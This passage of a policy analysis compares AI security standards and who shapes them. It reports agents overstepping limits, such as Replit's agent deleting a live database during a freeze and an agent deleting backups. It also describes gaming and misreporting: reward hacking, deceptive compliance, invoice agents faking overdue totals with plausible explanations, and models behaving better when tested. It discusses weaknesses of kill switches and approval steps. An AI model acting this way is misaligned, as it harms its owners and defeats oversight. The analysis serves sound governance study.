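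### Why incident counts miss rare disasters

Incident data helped correct a bias in the experts' vote on the list. Mend.io's article points out that practitioners concentrate on attackers, while in many recorded failures the model was wrong and other software relied on its output. The new method therefore ranked misinformation higher, even though it requires no attacker. Misinformation is not the same as misalignment, since a model can be wrong without pursuing an unintended aim.

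A count of incidents doesn't support Mend.io's added claim that these failures are the most expensive. It measures only how often failures happen, so a wrong answer that wastes an engineer's afternoon counts as much as one that bankrupts a company.

This is a serious problem for catastrophic risk. Suppose faulty agents delete customer records 1,000 times a year at an average cost of $10,000, for a total of $10 million a year. Suppose there is also a 1% chance each year that criminals use a model to cause $100 billion of damage. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $1 billion a year, a hundred times that of the deletions, but in 99 years out of 100 it adds nothing to the database.

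Scoring severity would help only if the scale went high enough. The 2017 web list rated technical impact as minor, moderate or severe, with one to three points, so an attack that kills thousands of people would get the same three points as the takeover of a server. That scale is sensible for comparing flaws in websites, but it would hide the size of the harm, which is the most important feature of catastrophic risk.

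Public databases also contain only reported cases. A company that catches its model misbehaving in a test may not publish the case, and if a model conceals what it did, there may be nothing to report.

The vote could make up for some of this, because experts can consider attacks that have not happened yet. OWASP's leaders have already accepted that a low count can mislead. They attributed the low number of recorded prompt injections to security teams' efforts to stop them, which they called a "defense effect". In 2017 the web list's leaders drew the opposite conclusion about cross-site request forgery, an attack that makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user never intended. OWASP removed it from the list because many programming frameworks had built-in protection and the flaw turned up in only 5% of applications.

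The two decisions are compatible, since a framework can protect a website automatically while defending against prompt injection still takes constant work. But they show that somebody has to interpret the numbers, and here that is mostly done by people who protect business software. They have a good idea of how often prompt injection would succeed without defences, but no similar experience of AI-assisted biological attacks.

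Another, simpler reason the list has no entry on such attacks is its audience, people who build applications on top of language models. A bank that adds a chatbot to its website has little control over whether the underlying model can answer questions about virology, while the company that trained the model has much more. This explains the omission from the list fairly well, but not from the project as a whole, whose charter covers both "security and safety risks" of generative AI. The project could publish a guide to catastrophic misuse without changing its mission, but there is no sign that anyone has proposed one.

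### Rogue agents in the agentic list

Misalignment has received more coverage. In December 2025 the project published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, about AI agents that use tools, remember earlier sessions and act on their own over several steps. Its tenth entry is Rogue Agents. In its launch announcement, OWASP (2025) described agents that showed "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action" and gave the example of Replit's coding agent, which had deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes.

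Summaries of this entry differ on whether a rogue agent requires an attacker. Indusface, a security company, says the entry covers misalignment that develops without an attacker. Zealynx's *OWASP ASI10 Explained* includes reward hacking and deceptive compliance, in which an agent appears to follow its instructions while doing something else. But Auth0, which sells login software, defines rogue agents as "compromised agents" that deviate from their intended scope, and Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* calls them "compromised or malicious" and compares them to insider threats.

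The difference matters because a company that expects only compromised agents will concentrate on keeping attackers out. Auth0's wording is similar to Palo Alto Networks', which makes it more likely that both took it from a common source than that Palo Alto Networks, a sponsor, narrowed the entry to suit its products. OWASP's own announcement includes misalignment.

Aikido, another security vendor, treats the entry as covering both compromised and misaligned agents. One of its examples is an agent that deletes backups to cut costs, which illustrates misalignment well because the owner did ask for lower costs. The recommended controls are strict governance, sandboxing, monitoring and a kill switch. All of these can work regardless of why the agent misbehaves. They are less useful for testing before deployment whether an agent would behave differently when it thinks nobody is watching, and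 a kill switch helps only if somebody notices the problem in time.

This entry is strong evidence against the idea that commercial standards bodies always leave misalignment out. The project covered the subject even though security vendors were among its sponsors and leaders and no law required it to. It probably did so because misaligned agents had begun to cost customers money, for example by deleting databases, and vendors could sell ways to prevent that. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* warns that a system can be "working as designed" and still take steps that a person would be unlikely to approve, and then recommends Microsoft products.

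The entry's coverage is limited for the same reason. Its examples describe companies losing data or money through their own agents. An agent that serves its owner well but harms other people would count as misaligned only if the owner objected.

The 2026 list for language models has no entry on misalignment because its leaders divided the work, so that this list covers a model as a component of an application and the agentic list covers a model that acts. This division is much better than the one between the EU's cybersecurity draft and its unfinished companions, because both OWASP lists are finished and equally voluntary, and the entry on Excessive Agency refers readers from one to the other.

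### Whether "Excessive Agency" also protects against misalignment

Excessive Agency, ranked third in 2026, is the best test of whether a standard can reduce harm from misalignment without being about misalignment. Infosecurity Magazine attributes the risk to excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy. Unexpected or ambiguous outputs can cause harm as well as manipulated ones, so no attacker is necessary. Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder, said this was the risk where the vote and the incidents matched most clearly.

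OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* recommends giving the model fewer and more limited tools, with narrower permissions. It also recommends having a person approve important actions and having other software, rather than the model, decide whether an action is allowed.

These measures would stop the invoice agent described earlier, which changed due dates because its manager wanted no overdue invoices. If the agent can read due dates but not edit them, the accounting system will block the change whether the agent misunderstood the manager, received a forged email or learned a bad goal in training. A developer who has never heard of misalignment can therefore prevent this kind of harm about as well as one who worries about it.

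The protection is weaker when the agent needs the permission to do its job. An agent that handles supplier disputes must be able to mark invoices as disputed. It could mark all of them and bring the overdue total to zero without taking any forbidden action. A human reviewer might catch this, but if the agent writes the explanation the reviewer reads, it can make each dispute look reasonable. The company would then also need the advance testing and independent records that a threat model for misalignment adds.

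Narrow permissions also require an owner who is willing to limit a useful tool. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that the cure for excessive agency is "more agency", because an AI system needs freedom to find and repair its own security gaps. He has a point about approval steps, since nobody can review in advance everything an agent might do. But his solution relies on the agent having the right goals, because more freedom also gives an agent with the wrong goals more ways to pursue them.

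Other companies face the same temptation whenever a competitor's agent does more with fewer interruptions. A voluntary list can do little to counter it, especially when strangers bear the losses.

In September 2026 the project accepted the donation of the Agent Control Standard, which could make such limits easier to apply. The standard is meant to extend OWASP's advice into enforcement while an agent is running. OWASP's *Identifying and tackling the risks of Gen AI systems and applications* introduces it with the argument that companies cannot rely on agents they can't see into. Neither that introduction nor the press release names the donor. Enforcement outside the model would help against a misaligned agent as well as a hijacked one, provided the agent cannot change the rules. WitnessAI, a new gold sponsor, has endorsed the standard, and vendors that can build products around it may get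 it into use faster than a safety organisation could.

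## ETSI, the Cloud Security Alliance and the Coalition for Secure AI

Companies support OWASP mainly by lending it their employees. ETSI, the Cloud Security Alliance and the Coalition for Secure AI also get most of their money from companies, through membership or sponsorship fees. If paying companies decide which threats a standard covers, the effect should be easiest to see in these three groups, but two other backers make it less clear. A government supplied the basis of ETSI's standard, and a philanthropic funder is paying the Alliance to write controls against catastrophic risk.

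### A UK code that became a European standard

ETSI is a non-profit association registered in France. Companies join it directly and pay a fee based on their turnover from electronic communications. Those that pay the most get the most votes when voting is weighted, which gives large manufacturers formal power. In CEN and CENELEC, a large manufacturer could only approximate that power by putting staff into several delegations. This difference helps explain the worry about foreign companies that reportedly led the European Commission to leave ETSI out of its request for AI Act standards.

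But even if large companies had extra weight while ETSI was drafting the text, they could not turn it into a European Standard by themselves, because national standards organisations must also approve one. ETSI first published its baseline requirements for AI security as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. National standards organisations then voted to approve a revised version, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI*. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025 as EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards.

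EN 304 223 gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because the Commission never asked ETSI for the standard. ETSI remained interested in the Act, though. Cadzow's slides on ETSI's AI work, *Polish presidency AI workshop*, list a project to compare the Act's needs with ETSI's plans and find the gaps.

According to the same slides, TS 104 223 is based on a UK public consultation on a code of practice. The trade association techUK adds in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* that the European Standard also builds on guidelines from the British and US cybersecurity agencies. The definition of end-users still refers to "the voluntary Code", wording left over from the British original. The UK government therefore had the advantage that companies gain in other committees by offering their internal policies as source material. ETSI credits the standard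 only to its technical committee on securing AI, so nobody can sort the authors by employer.

### The threats in EN 304 223

The standard has thirteen principles, which follow an AI system from design to disposal. Its introduction names data poisoning, indirect prompt injection and "model obfuscation", a term it doesn't define. Later provisions add:

- specially crafted inputs that make a model produce errors
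- model inversion, in which an attacker infers sensitive training data from a model's outputs
- membership inference, which reveals whether a particular record was in the training data
- reverse engineering of the model
- attacks through the interface that a developer offers to customers
- unauthorised access to data, and poorly documented or poorly secured components from outside

This is close to the OWASP AI Exchange's list, and ETSI cites the Exchange under ten of the thirteen principles. The citations show that a third formal committee, besides those for ISO/IEC 27090 and prEN 18282, had seen the Exchange's material. They don't prove that the drafters copied any of it, because their purpose is to point readers to related work.

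The standard also cites OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework on catastrophic risks from advanced models. The drafters therefore knew of the framework, but the standard names neither catastrophic misuse nor misalignment. The standard's scope is a good explanation for this omission, since it treats AI security as part of cybersecurity. The UK government also had a separate institute to test models for dangerous abilities, so its officials had less reason to include the subject in a baseline for ordinary businesses.

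Some provisions would help against a misaligned system anyway. Developers and operators must give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, and they must design it to withstand unexpected inputs and system failure as well as attacks. The provisions on noticing misbehaviour are weaker. Operators must log what the system does, but analysing the logs for unexpected behaviour is only recommended, so a company could meet the requirement without anyone reading them. Designing the system so that people can oversee it is also only recommended.

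The standard treats risk mainly from the company's side. Operators choose controls based on considerations that include cost, "in line with their corporate risk tolerance". People who never use the system appear as "affected entities", and the only provision that mentions them recommends supporting them during and after a security incident. The text grew out of a government's code, which suggests that cybersecurity specialists tend to write from the system owner's point of view whoever employs them, and that company participation alone may not explain the similar problem in ISO/IEC 42001.

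### How the Cloud Security Alliance earns its money

The Cloud Security Alliance publishes security frameworks, certifies people and keeps a public register of companies that have assessed themselves or passed an audit. According to ProPublica's *Cloud Security Alliance*, it is a business league, a type of non-profit under US tax law that exists to improve business conditions. It had income of $8.81 million in 2024, according to the tax return reproduced in Siviq's *Cloud Security Alliance*.

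| Source of income, 2024 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | $4.52 million | 51% |
| Event sponsorship | $2.42 million | 27% |
| Certification and training | $0.90 million | 10% |
| Direct platform purchases | $0.83 million | 9% |
| Research | $0.08 million | 1% |
| Investments and other | $0.07 million | 1% |

The return also groups certification, training and platform purchases under the Certificate of Cloud Security Knowledge, a qualification for individuals. These brought in $1.73 million and cost $1.14 million. Research publications cost $3.85 million and earned almost nothing. The Alliance gives away much of its research and relies on members, sponsors and students to pay for it. None of this income came from the AI Controls Matrix, which the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) released the following July.

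A company can now join the Alliance for $9,000 a year. The *CSA Corporate Membership Agreement* (2026) promises members a role in working groups and "a seat where the standards get set". Members also get twelve training licences, a discount on licensing the matrix and eligibility to become an auditor. The Alliance says a package with additional support costs $15,000. The fee doesn't buy a vote for the board, since the tax return records no members with the power to elect directors. But working groups write the controls, so a member that mainly wants to influence the list of threats hardly needs a board vote.

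### The AI Controls Matrix

The matrix is a large spreadsheet of things an organisation should do to secure its AI. Version 1.1 has 247 control objectives in 18 domains (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). It extends the Alliance's older matrix for cloud computing, so many of the controls concern ordinary matters such as encryption, data centres and employees' devices. One new domain, with 13 controls, covers model security, including prompt injection, poisoning and protection of model weights.

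The matrix links each control to one or more of nine threat categories, which ReversingLabs describes as the way the matrix adapts cloud controls to AI. The nine are model manipulation, data poisoning, sensitive data disclosure, model theft, model failure, insecure supply chains, insecure apps and plugins, denial of service, and loss of governance or compliance. Not all of them require an attacker, since data poisoning includes accidental corruption and a model that pursued an unintended aim could count as a model failure. Loss of governance or compliance concerns breaches of laws and policies, rather than loss of control.

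Bregkou, who works for the Alliance, credits the update to a working group and the wider research community but doesn't say who the contributors work for. At least one vendor took part in the first version. In *Cloud Security Alliance’s brand-new AI Controls Matrix (AICM v1.0)*, Precize welcomes being named as a contributor.

The Alliance also compares the matrix with five other frameworks, which is useful for a company that already follows one of them. It checks whether each control in the matrix has an equivalent in the other framework, but not the reverse. For example, 85 of the 247 controls have no equivalent in the EU AI Act. That count would not include a threat that the Act covers and the matrix omits. A buyer who sees "complete mappings" could easily assume that the Alliance has checked for both kinds of gap.

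A company that has worked through the matrix can earn Level 1 of the STAR for AI programme by answering 320 questions and entering the result in the Alliance's public register. Level 2 requires certification by an outside auditor. The Alliance can sell training, licences and services around this programme, so it benefits when more companies want to prove that their AI is secure. It has less reason to care which threats those companies worry about, as long as an auditor can check the controls.

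### Catastrophic-risk controls, paid for by a grant

The Alliance has begun to write controls for catastrophic risk. In April 2026 it announced the Catastrophic Risk Annex, an extension of the matrix, in *CSAI Foundation Announces Key Milestones to Secure the Agentic Control Plane*. The money comes from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a philanthropic funder of AI safety work. The CSAI Foundation's project page, *Catastrophic Risk Annex*, calls Coefficient Giving the "founding benefactor" but doesn't give the size of the grant.

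The CSAI Foundation is a charity that the Alliance set up for its AI work. Three of the Alliance's ten directors also sit on the foundation's board, and the two organisations share staff. The foundation's separate legal status probably made the grant easier, because donations to a business league like the Alliance are not tax deductible. ProPublica's records for 2011 to 2023 show contributions to the Alliance only in 2018, when it received about $214,000.

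Daniele Catteddu, the Alliance's chief technology officer, and John Yeoh, its chief scientific officer, lead the annex. They are writing the controls with a group of experts from AI safety, cybersecurity and national security. The CSAI Foundation does not name the group's members, but says the group is open to qualified experts and to members of the foundation's advisory committee. That committee includes people from frontier AI labs and cloud providers, according to the foundation, so companies the annex is meant for may help write it.

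The Cloud Security Alliance's plan is the best attempt so far to make loss of control something an auditor can check. *The Catastrophic Risk Annex* (2026) gives loss of human oversight and uncontrolled system behaviour as examples of the risks it covers. Auditors would test whether an AI system can get around human approval, whether limits on its actions stop it from gaining more access, and whether kill switches and rollback work under pressure. They would also check whether the company can detect unexpected behaviour.

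Suppose a company's agent manages servers and needs a person's approval to create new accounts. An auditor using today's matrix might confirm that the approval step exists and that the company keeps logs. Under the annex, the auditor should also give the agent a task it can finish faster by creating an account without approval, and check whether the approval step prevents this. The test would be less reliable if the model could recognise it as a test and behaved better as a result.

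The April plan is less specific about people who use AI to cause mass casualties. Its list of things to test includes resistance to jailbreaks, which would make it harder to get forbidden instructions out of a model, but the plan doesn't mention biological weapons. The national-security experts may add them to the planned catalogue of high-risk scenarios.

The annex has no published controls yet. Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance for Agentic AI* (2026) noted that the April announcement contained no control text. In August, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) still said the group would develop the controls, although the original schedule had the first phase ending in September. In late November, the CSAI Foundation listed the project as "advancing", and the foundation's three newest publications were on other subjects. Pilot audits are due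 in 2027, and the finished annex is due in December of that year.

### What the grant implies about crowding out

The grant is good evidence that funding affects which threats a standards body covers. When the Alliance published the matrix in July 2025, its mission already allowed it to write controls for loss of human oversight. Nine months later it announced that it would write them, with outside money. AI systems had also become more autonomous by then, and the Alliance gives that as its reason. It might eventually have written the annex without a grant, but probably later or on a smaller scale, since it had spent more than it earned in 2024.

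The same case is evidence that commercial members don't deliberately exclude catastrophic risk. The CSAI Foundation lists Coefficient Giving among the organisations underwriting its mission, alongside Rubrik, Qualys and Zscaler, which sell security or data protection. There is no sign that any of the three companies objected. It seems more likely that members hadn't asked for controls for catastrophic risk because their customers weren't asking for them.

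Vendors can also contribute new material, and may keep more control over it. The April announcement also thanked Vanta, a member company, for contributing a specification for controlling what AI agents do while they run. The specification's founder, Herman Errico, stayed on as chair of the working group. Coefficient Giving paid for the annex, but the Alliance's own staff lead it.

Rubrik may have a commercial interest in the annex. It sells backup and recovery software, so tests of rollback could help its sales, and it is the lead benefactor of the foundation's AI Resilience Center of Excellence, a stakeholder in the project. But the April plan already included rollback, several months before the centre opened, and a company that had lost control of an agent would want a way to undo the damage, whichever vendor supplied it.

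If the annex succeeds, catastrophic risk could become commercially important. The plan includes training for assessors and entries in the public register, so auditors could charge for checking the controls and developers could advertise that they passed. That would give the Alliance a reason to maintain the annex after the grant runs out, but it would also create pressure to write tests that paying customers can pass.

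### The Coalition for Secure AI

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is a project of OASIS Open, which MeriTalk describes as a non-profit consortium for open standards. OASIS is unrelated to OWASP. Google spent about a year assembling the group before its launch in July 2024, according to the company's *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations*. David LaBianca of Google became co-chair of the governing board.

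CoSAI (2024) named six premier sponsors at launch: Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA and PayPal. The other founders were Amazon, Anthropic, Cisco, Chainguard, Cohere, GenLab, OpenAI and Wiz. Security vendors were more prominent a year later, when *Coalition for Secure AI Marks First Anniversary* (2025) listed eleven premier sponsors, five of which mainly sell security: Palo Alto Networks, Protect AI, Snyk, Trend Micro and Zscaler. Intel was no longer listed.

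The governing board directs the project, and a technical steering committee of experts from companies and universities oversees the workstreams. The first three workstreams covered the AI supply chain, preparing security teams for the effects of AI, and the governance of AI security risks. In June 2025, CoSAI's *Coalition for Secure AI Welcomes Palo Alto Networks and Snyk* (2025) announced a fourth workstream, on AI agents, and a paper on supply-chain risks. CoSAI published principles for securing agents in July.

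At its launch, CoSAI focused on model theft, data poisoning, prompt injection, inference attacks and "scaled abuse", as Our Today reported. The table compares that list with EN 304 223 and the Alliance's matrix.

| Threat | EN 304 223 | AI Controls Matrix | CoSAI at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prompt injection | Yes | Under model manipulation | Yes |
| Copying or stealing the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
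| Extracting training data | Yes | Under sensitive data disclosure | Under inference attacks |
| Failure without an attacker | System failure and unexpected behaviour | Model failure | Not named |
| Use of AI to harm outsiders | Not named | No category of its own | Possibly under scaled abuse |
| Loss of control | Not named | Planned for the annex | Not named |

Of the three groups, CoSAI is the least likely to have left out misalignment and catastrophic misuse for lack of expertise. Its founders include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which all employ people who study these subjects. Google even wrote that the group would address risks "over the horizon". But the three companies already had another place to work on these subjects, the Frontier Model Forum, which they had founded with Microsoft a year before CoSAI.

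This division of labour is reasonable for the developers, which can follow both bodies' work. It is less helpful to a company that buys an agent and reads only CoSAI's guidance. That company needs to know that an agent can take harmful steps even when no one is attacking it, though it has no need to know how to test a model for virology skills. CoSAI's workstream on agents could include this warning in its guidance without changing the group's purpose.

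### MOSAIC and the attempt to share definitions

The Cloud Security Alliance and CoSAI now coordinate with OWASP through MOSAIC (Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination), which seven organisations formed on 21 April 2026 at an invitation-only forum in Arlington, Virginia. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff and co-hosted the forum, lists the other founders as OWASP, NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance, CoSAI, the Center for Internet Security and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning. ETSI, ISO, IEC, CEN and CENELEC were not founders.

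The members plan to share their schedules and drafts on a common platform run under OWASP's principles of openness, fairness and integrity. They also want to agree on what "safety", "security" and "risk" mean. The OWASP AI Exchange contributed a taxonomy that links related terms and controls in different standards. Rob van der Veer said the aim was to connect existing frameworks rather than build another.

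A company that sells AI software to a bank and a hospital may have to answer one questionnaire based on the Alliance's matrix and another based on OWASP's lists. If the terms in the matrix and the lists were linked, the company could do most of that work once. Researchers could also compare standards more easily and see which threats each one leaves out, provided that the links run in both directions.

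The evidence that conflicting guidance has caused harm is weaker than the announcement suggests. The SANS Institute cites its own survey, in which 60% of organisations said their teams lacked the skills to deal with current threats and 27% reported breaches linked to such gaps. Teams may lack these skills because ten documents disagree, but also because they are short of money or time. Rob Lee, the institute's head of AI, makes a more direct case when he says that students get different answers about which framework to follow.

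The main danger is that a shared definition could make a gap in all the members' work look deliberate. Suppose the members define security as protection against attackers and safety as protection against unintended harm. An agent that deletes records on its own initiative would then be a safety problem. That would be fine if one member took on safety, but most write for security teams, and each could cite the definition as a reason to leave the agent to somebody else.

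The definition of risk may matter even more, given the earlier dispute over ISO/IEC 42001. If the members count only losses to the organisation, a company can follow all their advice without ever considering harm to people outside it. The members did not say which definition they preferred.

The sponsors overlap as well. Palo Alto Networks, Snyk and Trend Micro have supported both CoSAI and OWASP's GenAI Security Project, and Zscaler has supported CoSAI and the CSAI Foundation. The members are not fully independent of one another, though this doesn't mean that they coordinate their positions.

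MOSAIC could also draw its members' attention to a threat that most of them have neglected. Any "mature initiative working seriously on AI security" can apply to join, though the founders still had to decide how to admit new members. A safety organisation might qualify if it presented its work as security. It may not need to join, because the Alliance is already a member and could propose the annex's scenarios for the shared taxonomy once the expert group has written them.

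## NIST, its consortium and the change from safety to security

NIST has a seat in the US group that contributes to SC 42 and is one of the founders of MOSAIC, but it can issue its own guidance without a vote by countries or companies. Its staff, who work for the Commerce Department, usually publish a draft, invite comments from anyone and then revise it. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on one such draft, SP 2400-801, which covers how to measure "uplift", meaning how much AI adds to what a person could do without it.

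Commenting on NIST drafts is free, so a small charity can take part more easily than it can in ISO or CEN. But NIST's staff decide which comments to accept, and the president's appointees decide what the staff work on, so anyone who wants to add a threat to a NIST document has to persuade one of these groups.

### Who belongs to the consortium

NIST also gets help from a consortium of outside organisations, which it announced in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium. Each member signs a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract under which a federal laboratory works with outsiders. Members offer expertise, data, models, products or meeting space. Individuals can't join, and an organisation must name every employee who takes part, even informally.

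The members' list that NIST updated on 20 October 2026 has 190 entries, which fall roughly into these groups:

| Type of member | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 99 | 52% |
| Trade and industry bodies | 14 | 7% |
| Universities | 44 | 23% |
| Non-profits, think tanks and professional bodies | 29 | 15% |
| Government bodies | 2 | 1% |
| Hard to place | 2 | 1% |

Three universities appear twice, and a few organisations could go in more than one row. Companies and their associations make up 59% of the list. They include most of the best-known US AI developers, as well as banks, law firms, the tractor manufacturer Deere and the seed company Beck's Superior Hybrids. The two government bodies are the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and the State of Kansas.

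At least nine consortium members work mainly on catastrophic risk, misalignment or closely related policy: Apollo Research, ALTER, the Center for AI Safety, the Centre for the Governance of AI, FAR AI, the Future of Life Institute, METR, Redwood Research and SaferAI. They make up only about 5% of the list, but that is a larger share than in the US group for SC 42, which had one such organisation among 42. The consortium also includes civil rights and privacy groups, such as the National Fair Housing Alliance and the World Privacy Forum.

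The consortium has no trade union among its members. Its first membership list, which NIST (2024) published that February, included the AFL-CIO's technology institute as a provisional member. Membership later passed 280 but has since fallen by about a third. Of the 22 organisations originally listed under the letter A, seven remain. Accenture and the chipmaker AMD are also gone, so the departures don't look like a purge of critics. NIST required existing members to sign an amended agreement in 2026, and some may have declined or let their agreements lapse.

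### What members can and can't decide

The terms for joining give members no vote on NIST's documents. Members can contribute text and tests through task groups, but NIST reserves the right to change the consortium's activities to suit government priorities. NIST screens applicants and accepts those with complete applications in the order they apply, a process that does not balance companies against other groups.

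The agreement also restricts what members may say in public. In July 2026 NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* gave them a fixed paragraph to describe their membership and added, "Any further public statements should not be made." A member that plans an opinion article has to send NIST the draft for clearance. NIST has a good reason to stop companies from using their membership to advertise, but the rule is much broader than that purpose requires.

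If METR proposed a test for agents that conceal what they are doing and the task group rejected it, METR could not easily tell anyone. Outsiders therefore can't conclude from members' silence that nobody proposed such a test. They can't check the minutes either. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported in May 2026 that NIST had published no records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments.

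### The dispute over RAND

The most prominent complaint about participation at NIST in 2023 and 2024 was that people worried about catastrophic risk had too much influence, which is the opposite of the crowding-out claim.

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and NIST set up the US AI Safety Institute to carry out part of it. On 2 November, NIST officials told staff of the House Science Committee that they intended to give research grants to two outside groups without any apparent competition, according to a spokesperson for the committee's chair. The officials did not mention this plan at a public session on 17 November or a briefing for congressional staff on 11 December.

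Three Republicans and three Democrats on the committee wrote to NIST on 14 December. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* (2023) quoted their complaint that findings in AI safety research "are often self-referential" and go uncorrected by outside experts. They also pointed to disagreements over basic definitions. They asked NIST to hold the research to the same scientific standards as other federally funded work, but didn't ask it to ignore catastrophic risk.

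The letter did not name the two groups, but Politico reported that one was RAND, a large research organisation that also devised a set of security levels for protecting AI models from theft. The story, available as a repost titled *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, relies on two anonymous sources, one of whom worked for a major technology company. RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, which supported many causes associated with effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible using evidence and reason. Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving and is paying for the Cloud Security Alliance's catastrophic-risk controls.

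Critics cited by Politico argued that effective altruists, including RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, put too much weight on catastrophic risks for which there was little evidence. Some suspected that effective altruism's ties to leading AI companies served to weaken competitors or distract regulators from existing harms. Rumman Chowdhury, co-founder of the non-profit Humane Intelligence, warned of "ideological and political perspectives wrapped up in scientific language".

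NIST replied that it had made no decisions, was looking at ways to hold a competition for research partnerships, and kept its scientific independence. A footnote in the letter presented RAND's report on AI and biological weapons as an example of work without academic peer review. According to a repost of the updated story, RAND objected that the report had been through its usual quality checks, including peer review. Both claims could be true, because a research organisation can have its reports reviewed without submitting them to an academic journal.

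The institute's small budget made this kind of dispute likely. It was to receive up to $10 million to get started, less than RAND received in AI and biosecurity grants from one philanthropic funder in a single year. An agency with so little money has to borrow experts, and those who fund the experts influence which ones it can get. Companies have the same advantage in JTC 21, where they pay their employees to attend.

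### RAND's part in the mandate

A more serious allegation was that RAND had helped write the executive order. In a September 2024 letter, Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, asked Matheny to explain RAND's role (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Cruz cited a Politico report that RAND staff had given the White House substantial drafts, particularly for the part of the order that covered NIST's work. A RAND spokesperson had described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) included another reply, that RAND exists to study important topics and share its research.

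Cruz also wrote that the order contained all six recommendations a RAND official had given Congress a month earlier. The overlap shows that the White House and RAND agreed, but other people may have recommended the same things. Much of the letter concerns alleged censorship on social media, which has little to do with standards. Cruz also called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of AI companies, but the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz financed it.

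There were financial and personal connections, though. Matheny had been a member of the trust that helps oversee Anthropic. Moskovitz owned a stake in Anthropic reportedly worth about $500 million, which he moved to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. That article revived the dispute in 2026. Ben Buchanan, who had worked on AI in the Biden White House, replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior staff, and that both Biden and Trump had used the same legal authority to hire AI experts.

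If RAND did shape the order, it influenced NIST's mandate, and therefore which threats NIST covered, without needing a seat in the consortium. A company that lobbies over the European Commission's request for standards seeks the same kind of influence. RAND's role would be a weaker basis for accusing NIST's own staff of bias, because they had to do what the order required.

### The reported revolt over Paul Christiano

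In March 2024, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that staff had threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to the institute. They reportedly feared that his association with effective altruism, and with the view that the long-term future deserves priority, would compromise the institute's objectivity. The story relied on at least two anonymous sources with "direct knowledge of the situation" but did not identify them as NIST employees.

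Christiano had technical qualifications for the job. He was a former OpenAI researcher who had pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. But he had also put the chance that AI development ends in "doom" at 50%, as Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* noted when he became the institute's head of AI safety in April. (The headline exaggerates, since Elizabeth Kelly was the director.)

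Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists defended the choice of Christiano, whom he considered "extremely qualified" to work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The executive order specifically included such work among NIST's tasks. Kaushik still understood the reported unease, because NIST's scientists were used to careful measurement and the institute would have to evaluate hypothetical risks.

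His defence is fairly persuasive about chemical and biological weapons, since the order required that work regardless of who did it. It is weaker on how an institute with few staff would divide its time among all its tasks. No draft came to light in either dispute showing that effective altruists had removed another threat. In its first call for consortium members, NIST asked for expertise in responsible AI and in how people work with AI systems, so it had not limited the subject to catastrophes.

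### How the change of government altered the threats

The Trump administration began to reshape the institute soon after taking office. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". A week later, Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) reported that the institute was a target of mass firings of probationary employees. Most of its staff were on probation because the institute was so new.

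NIST then removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of consortium members in a new agreement, according to EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a repost of a March 2025 Wired story. It asked members to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". It also dropped the work of developing tools to label synthetic content and trace its origin, which can help people spot deepfakes. In April, Whitford (2025) reported in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that the instruction on ideological bias had begun to reach NIST's scientists and their partners.

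Smith (2025) criticised the new terms as short-sighted in *AI Bias Is Not Ideological. It's Science*. The previous agreement had encouraged researchers to look for discrimination in models' outputs, which they can measure. For example, they can give a hiring model two applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the scores. This kind of test meets the demand for measurement in the House committee's letter at least as well as most research on catastrophic risk does. The administration therefore can't have dropped fairness merely because the evidence was thin.

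On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (Commerce Department, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (MeriTalk, *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*). But the centre would still cover some of the most serious threats, examining "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025). It would also look for malign foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems.

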